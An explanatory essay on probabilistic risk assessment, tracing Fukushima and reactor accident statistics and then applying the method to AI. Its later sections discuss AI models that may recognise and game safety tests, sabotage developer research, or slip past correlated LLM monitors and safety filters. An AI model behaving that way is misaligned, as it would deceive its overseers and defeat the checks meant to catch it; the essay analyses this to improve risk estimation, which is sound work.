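NUREG-1150 did cover some causes that could strike a whole plant at once. It calculated the risk from earthquakes and fires at Surry and Peach Bottom, but not at the other three plants. For earthquakes, it used two different estimates of how often strong shaking occurs, one from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Electric Power Research Institute, and reported the results for each separately.

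### The earthquake and the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three reactors were running at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and all three shut down safely. The earthquake cut the outside power, but the diesel generators took over. About an hour after the shutdown, a tsunami about 14 metres high came over sea defences that TEPCO had designed for 5.7 metres. *Learning how to Learn from Failures* (Labib, 2014) traces the accident to a single weakness shared by the generators, which stood below ground level where the water could reach them.

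Fukushima Daiichi had 13 backup generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju (2014) calculates in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 100 billion. A competent analyst would allow for shared failures, but a β estimated from ordinary breakdowns wouldn't have helped, because the chance of losing the generators together depended on how often large tsunamis reach that stretch of coast.

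Debris in the wave also damaged the pumps that used seawater to carry heat away from the reactors. Siu, Compton and colleagues (2016) report in *PSA Technology Reminders and Challenges Revealed by the Great East Japan Earthquake* that trucks with mobile generators began to reach the site about six hours after the blackout, but workers didn't get the first connection, at Unit 2, working until the following afternoon. Minutes later, hydrogen from the overheated fuel in Unit 1 exploded and wrecked the connection. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

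Power from the surviving generator, at Unit 6, saved the Unit 5 reactor. At Fukushima Daini, a few miles away, the tsunami also caused serious flooding, but one of four outside power lines still worked and the operators prevented core damage.

### What TEPCO had calculated

TEPCO's PRAs had put the core damage frequency at Fukushima Daiichi at about one in a million per reactor-year at full power. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), these PRAs covered only internal events, which excludes earthquakes and tsunamis. They included station blackout, but TEPCO had analysed each reactor separately and assumed that a reactor without power could get it from a neighbouring reactor.

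TEPCO's estimate of one core damage accident in a million years left out much of the risk. Japan's 2006 earthquake guidelines told plant owners to design for shaking that occurs about once in 10,000 years. If a plant survived nine out of ten earthquakes worse than that, earthquakes alone would still damage its core about 10 times in a million years, ten times TEPCO's entire estimate. Improving the pumps and valves in the existing fault trees would have made almost no difference to the total.

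The rules didn't require TEPCO to go further. In 2003 the Japanese regulator left PRA to the plant owners' discretion, and in March 2011 there were no guidelines for tsunami PRA. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers had published a method for choosing a design wave, but it gave no probabilities. The society then worked on a probabilistic method, completing a draft in 2009 and a final report in 2011.

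After 2002, TEPCO raised the wave height it expected to 5.7 metres. Labib writes that a tsunami higher than the sea defences "was actually foreseen in 2007" and calculated as likely within the plant's lifetime, but the defences were not changed. His account is second-hand, comes from a teaching workshop and gives no figure for the likelihood, so "likely" may be too strong. TEPCO's president, Naomi Hirose, later admitted that the company was at fault for not taking precautions. He thought watertight seals on the doors "could have saved everything".

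### A failure of the method or of its use?

M. V. Ramana, a physicist at Princeton, concluded within six weeks of the accident that PRA itself had failed. In an essay in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), he argued that severe accidents happen far more often than PRAs predict, and that the method handles shared causes badly. He cited a PRA for the EPR, a new French reactor, which estimated that a total loss of outside power would lead to core damage once in 12 million years. Ramana wrote that the PRA arrived at this figure by treating the other failures as essentially random and independent. He thought that designers would always be surprised, because nobody can list every way in which a complex system may fail. In 2007 an earthquake at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had opened a hole in a basement wall by dragging down buried cables. A company official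 said at the time that this had been "beyond our imagination".

The Japanese government drew a different conclusion in its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency, admitting that the country's plants had not always used PRA effectively to reduce risk. Britain's nuclear regulator agreed that better use of PRA could have helped to prevent such accidents from escalating. On this view, the tsunami did not show that PRA had failed, because nobody had used it to assess the risk from tsunamis.

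This second reading fits the evidence about TEPCO better. A flood that disables every generator at a plant is not hard to imagine, and in 1978 the Lewis Committee had listed tsunamis among the shared causes of failure. But the neglect went well beyond TEPCO. Siu, Compton and colleagues, who work for the NRC, write that many PRA specialists around the world had not regarded external hazards as essential and had generally discounted floods. They did so despite floods at the Blayais plant in France in 1999 and at Madras in India in 2004. If specialists everywhere tend to leave out the hazards that are hardest to quantify, their risk estimates will tend to be too low, and to that extent Ramana is right.

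A tsunami PRA might also have given poor answers. Nobody has good data on waves that come once in thousands of years. Some analysts assume that any flood above a certain height destroys the core. That assumption makes a higher sea wall look more valuable than it is and leaves out the benefit of watertight doors, such as those Hirose wished he had installed. When the NRC had US plants inspected after Fukushima, the inspections showed that leaky seals could create a significant risk at water levels well below those the plants were designed for.

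Estimating the risk from several reactors on one site needed new methods. Suppose that two neighbouring reactors each have a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year. If their accidents are independent, both cores will be damaged in the same year about once in 10 billion years. If one accident in ten has a cause that damages both cores, this will happen about once in a million years, or 10,000 times as often. The NRC has since attempted this calculation for a whole site. Its analysts listed everything the reactors had in common, gave each item a coupling factor, and calculated how often more than one core would be damaged.

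### Comparing the predictions with the record

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. A core damage frequency of one per 10,000 reactor-years, a common safety target for older plants, would imply about 1.5 accidents over that time. Raju counts eight: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima.

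If accidents are independent and the rate is constant, the number of accidents follows the Poisson distribution. With a rate λ per reactor-year and T reactor-years, the chance of exactly n accidents is:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

With λT at 1.5, the chance of eight or more accidents is about 1.7 in 10,000. But a single tsunami caused three of the eight. Raju counts them separately because the 15,000 reactor-years include the running time of all three reactors, and this is the right way to estimate an average rate. The Poisson formula, however, assumes that accidents are independent, so for this test it is better to count Fukushima as one accident.

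The number of accidents also depends on how an accident is defined. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, and cites a common definition of core damage as the melting of 1% of the core. The count excludes Saint-Laurent, where about 50 kilograms of fuel melted in 1969.

| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
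|---|---|---|---|
| Raju's list, Fukushima as three | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.017% |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 1 in 2,500 | 0.45% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list, Fukushima as three | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 1.9% |
| Wheatley and colleagues' list, Fukushima as one | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 19% |

A worldwide average of one accident per 10,000 reactor-years is therefore doubtful on Raju's list but quite possible on the shorter one. Much lower averages are implausible on either list. If the true rate were one per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents would be about 1 in 2,000. At TEPCO's rate of one per million reactor-years, that chance would be less than one in a million.

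Raju challenged the accident rates that manufacturers give for new reactors, which range from 1 to 7 in 10 million. He started by treating every possible rate as equally plausible, then updated on the accident record. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, he found a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸ that the true rate was as low as the manufacturer's figure for the EPR.

He then assumed that reactors had become safer since the early commercial plants, but by a factor of at most 50, and still got only about 1 in 10¹¹. The EPR's figure is more than 500 times lower than the historical average, so this limit almost ruled it out from the start. His list included no reactors of the new designs, and the record of old plants can neither refute nor support a claim about a new one, so the manufacturers' figures rest on calculation alone.

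In 2013 an NRC commissioner, George Apostolakis, started a project to answer such criticism, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues wrote up the results. They mainly object that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Recent US PRAs that include external events put core damage frequencies between 4 and 100 in a million per reactor-year, with an average of about 50. The US record alone doesn't contradict that average, since one accident in 3,840 reactor-years gives a 90% range of 10 to 800 in a million. Across the whole US fleet, the PRA average implies about a 1 in 200 chance of a core damage accident each year, the same as WASH-1400 had calculated for 100 reactors. Siu and colleagues call this largely a coincidence, since WASH-1400 had not quantified the risk from earthquakes or fires.

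The objection to pooling reactors' records is fair, but some pooling is necessary because a single plant will almost never run long enough for its own record to contradict its PRA. Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling on the grounds that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. They also add near-accidents to the sample, much as the 1982 precursor study did.

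They found that the US core damage frequency had fallen about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, more than Raju's assumption allowed. Their estimate for the years since 1980 is about 60 in a million, close to the PRA average. This is the best evidence that the US figures are roughly right, but it isn't fully independent, because the probability that a near-accident would have become a real one comes from PRA models. Wheatley and colleagues cite an NRC report that found these models had failed to capture 30% of the significant US precursors between 2000 and 2010.

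Near-accidents also gave little warning of the accident in Japan. The estimate for Japan, South Korea and India together is about 140 in a million without the events of March 2011, similar to that for western Europe, and about 1,350 in a million with them. Outside the United States, the probabilities behind these figures are very rough, because they come from each incident's score on an international severity scale.

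### Japanese PRA since 2011

Since December 2013 Japan has required the owners of restarted reactors to carry out a PRA every five years and publish it. For the pressurised water reactors now back in service, these PRAs cover earthquakes and tsunamis as well as internal events.

Estimated core damage frequencies for these Japanese reactors are still remarkably low. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants "So Safe"?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 of them with American reactors of the same generation. It covers only internal events, so that differences in local earthquakes and floods don't affect the result. The Japanese frequencies range from 0.75 to 4.3 in a million, roughly a tenth of the American ones on average, and some are as low as those for new American designs.

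Narukawa and colleagues don't believe the Japanese plants are ten times safer. An emergency facility that owners added after Fukushima cuts the frequency by only about half, and some American plants also have the automatic equipment that lowers the figures for several Japanese plants. Japanese analysts assume lower failure rates for some important components, including diesel generators, and Narukawa and colleagues suspect other modelling choices matter too. They didn't rerun the PRAs with American data, so they can't say how much each choice contributes, and part of the gap may be real.

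Apostolakis has described a "10⁻⁶ culture" in Japan, in which analysts expect a PRA to give a result of about one in a million. Earlier Japanese figures give this some support, because the new core damage frequencies for many of the plants are higher than those the owners reported in 2004, even though the plants have since gained safety equipment.

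## Lessons drawn for AI from the nuclear experience

Since 2025 several researchers have tried to apply PRA, or its history, to general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and software agents, which can do many different tasks. They have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often one might happen, just as Rasmussen's team had no meltdowns.

### A workbook for AI risks

The most detailed proposal is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, who have turned the method into a spreadsheet for developers, outside evaluators and regulators.

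The assessor starts from a list of hazards in four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. Each category divides into finer ones, down to single hazards. For each hazard, the assessor assumes that it reaches the highest level plausible for that system, holds everything else fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. A system can cause harm by performing a useful task badly, but also by being good at something dangerous. Nuclear PRA offers little guidance on the second kind of harm, because equipment such as a cooling pump endangers people only when it fails.

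Next, the assessor traces the steps from the hazard to the harm, forwards as in an event tree or backwards as in a fault tree, and estimates each step given the ones before it. In the simplest case:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

Tests can supply evidence for a step. For example, a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, might get past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts. The assessor can use that figure as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

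Because most of the inputs are rough, assessors choose bands instead of exact numbers. Each likelihood band covers a factor of ten, from above 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 million, with a separate band for the practically impossible. The six severity bands start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with rough equivalents in money and other damage. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, an event that kills 700 to 40,000 people and has a chance above 1 in 10 scores 7. An event that kills at least 500 million and has a chance between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 also scores 7. At the bottom of these bands, the first event has 70 expected deaths and the second has 500.

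For every scenario, the assessor has to write down the assumptions, the quality of the evidence, the known uncertainties and how much the result would change if a key assumption were wrong. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. Such records would let outsiders check the reasoning, which was very hard with WASH-1400.

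The overall score is less convincing. Wisakanto and colleagues set it to the highest risk level of any scenario, so that milder scenarios don't dilute it. WASH-1400 added up the probabilities of its accident sequences, because small risks accumulate. A hundred separate scenarios with a 1 in 10,000 chance each make a total of about 1 in 100, but the overall score would be the same as for one alone. The score can show which dangers to deal with first, but not how likely a catastrophe is. A reader could add up the probabilities of the scenarios in the assessor's log, provided the scenarios don't overlap.

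Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, that the workbook's examples may narrow an assessor's imagination, and that no current method deals fully with unknown unknowns. They also call for better ways to model failures that several AI systems share.

### What other industries require

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probabilistic requirements with deterministic ones. Under a deterministic requirement, the designer must show that the system can withstand a particular event, however unlikely. The AEC's old list of "credible" accidents worked this way.

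Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, with developers modeling the risks, independent experts checking the models, and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance. They also point out that a capability score is only an input to such a model. A company that reports its system's score on a hacking test has measured a source of risk, but not the likelihood or size of the harm.

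The deterministic half is harder to copy. Engineers can give guarantees about a reactor because they designed its parts. An AI model learns its behaviour from data, through training that sets billions of internal numbers nobody can yet read like a blueprint. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend research into provably safe AI. Until that research succeeds, hard rules will work better for a model's surroundings, such as the computers it can reach, than for its behaviour.

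Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. As Touzet and colleagues note, signatories agree to model "systemic" risks. They also have to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can do so in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer wants AI risk expressed in numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building smarter-than-human AI under present conditions, published the essay in December 2025. According to the essay, a well-run refinery will routinely accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from any one source. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median chance of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction.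 The physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave the wartime atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published its residual risk, the risk that remains after all its safeguards.

The survey figure is only a collection of opinions, like the AEC's poll of experts in the 1950s. It also covers the whole field, not one project in one year, as the MIRI engineer concedes. But even if 5% is a thousand times too high, the chance is 1 in 20,000, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

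### Is the nuclear case relevant?

Jonah Sinick examined WASH-1400 for a project on whether people can know in advance what to do about AI. A draft by two researchers had praised the study for predicting details of the Three Mile Island accident. In *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sinick concluded that the case had little relevance to AI because many people were already worried about reactors, the work was highly specific to its field, and it made a huge number of small predictions instead of a few striking ones. He saw one resemblance, that people had not dealt adequately with the risk, but thought many other cases would share it.

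Parts of the post are weak. Sinick suggested that Chernobyl might show that Three Mile Island was no fluke if the two accidents had the same cause, but commenters replied that the causes were entirely different. He also gave WASH-1400 slight credit for discussing tidal waves, although the study rated the danger as negligible. Still, he reasonably concluded that partly foreseeing one reactor accident doesn't show that anyone can foresee what AI will do. Whether PRA could work for AI is a different question. Pump failure rates are specific to reactors, but analysts in any field can wrongly multiply probabilities as if they were independent.

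The relevance of the nuclear experience depends on how far AI differs from a reactor in the things that PRA relies on, starting with data. Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates from chemical works and power stations, but AI assessors have no such records for most of the steps in their scenarios. They can, however, easily test a model thousands of times. If a safeguard stops all of 10,000 simulated attacks, its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. That limit applies to real attacks only if they resemble the simulated ones, and even then a million attacks could produce 300 successes. Scarce data widen the error bands, perhaps by several factors of ten, but an analyst can still do the calculation.

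Reactors also change slowly, so analysts could study the Surry plant for WASH-1400 and again 15 years later for NUREG-1150. AI companies replace their models within months, and *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a web page about Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, warns that assessments may quickly go out of date. An analyst can reuse old results with a wider error band if the new model resembles the old one, but those results may be worthless if its abilities have jumped. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists such jumps among the limitations in its *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the dangers of its own systems.

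The lack of a known physical route to harm is a more serious problem. WASH-1400 could argue that a large release of radioactivity required the fuel to melt, so it could identify the safety systems that mattered even if it missed some causes of melting. AI has no single event that must occur before serious harm. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a model doesn't divide into parts with known functions, and that it may fail in new ways. Ramana's objection that nobody can list every failure therefore applies more strongly to AI. The total risk can't be calculated, because the sum of the known scenarios leaves out an unknown amount of risk.

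An estimate for one well-defined threat is more realistic, because the threat may have a bottleneck. Terrorists who get a virus design from a chatbot still have to make the virus. A model that sabotages its developer's research has to act through computers that the developer can monitor.

Finally, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested, which a pump does not. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game the tests of their intentions. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would fail each test half the time, independently. Ten passes in a row reduce the chance to about 1 in 20,000. But if a dangerous model recognises every test and behaves well, the chance stays at 5% however many tests the model passes. Widening the error bands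 would not help in this case, because the tests provide no information about whether the model is dangerous.

Saboteurs posed a similar difficulty for WASH-1400 because they can also adapt to defences, and the report left them out of its total risk estimate. AI assessors can instead assume that the model will try to do harm and estimate only the chance that the safeguards stop it, with human testers playing the part of the model. This keeps part of the method usable, though the estimate is too optimistic if the model is better at evading safeguards than the testers are.

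### Safeguards that fail together

AI monitors can fail together, much as two generators in one flooded basement can. Companies use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to watch other models for dangerous behaviour and to grade their answers. One deception may fool two such monitors if they come from the same model or learned from much the same text, so an analyst who multiplies their failure rates may underestimate the chance that both fail.

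*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the public leaderboard Helm, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers, and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 13%.

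Two models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Buying the second monitor from another company may therefore help less than expected, and the problem may grow as models improve. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, the graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake.

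The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't serve as β in the beta-factor model, where β is how often one fails when the other does. Some of the agreement may come from badly written questions, and exam questions are a poor substitute for attacks.

Later work comes closer to providing the data a PRA needs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.24 between the errors of different models used as judges. If two monitors each miss 1 attack in 20 and their errors have this correlation, both will miss about 1 attack in 72, compared with 1 in 400 if they fail independently. The errors of two copies of one model that differed only in their random training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so the second copy added little.

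Larger panels have the same weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges. The standard formula is:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to two independent judges when ρ is about 0.44.

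A proof by Chen, cited in the same paper, shows that correlations between pairs of safeguards still don't determine how often all the safeguards fail at once. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and that any two of them both miss 2%. The share of attacks that gets past all three could be anywhere from none to 2%. The analyst has to measure these triple failures directly, which is hard because they are rare. It may be easier to add a safeguard that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as cutting off internet access.

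Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The MIRI engineer calls these hidden failures and compares them to a flat spare tire, which drivers discover only when they need it. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points to one that Anthropic disclosed. A gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As with the two valves at Surry, the remedy is regular testing, which a company can do without knowing the absolute risk.

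### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic states its conclusions in words, and in its August 2026 report it calls undetected severe and pervasive misalignment in its models "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company bases this conclusion on four arguments, drawn from its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they don't share a weakness. But if models can recognise tests, both the test results for the current models and much of the experience with earlier ones become doubtful. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations.

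*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

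METR's finding resembles the Lewis Committee's verdict on WASH-1400, though METR doesn't make the comparison. Both sets of reviewers found more confidence than the evidence could support. But the Lewis Committee was examining a numerical estimate, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and experience can provide evidence against a number, as Three Mile Island did. It is much harder to say what experience, short of a catastrophe, would be evidence against a claim that risk is "low".

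The reviewers also depended on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. METR had much wider access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

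Anthropic's reports also cover the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low". By August Anthropic was calling the risk "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with that rating for Anthropic's mid-July models, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this second review in November, almost four months after the date it assessed.
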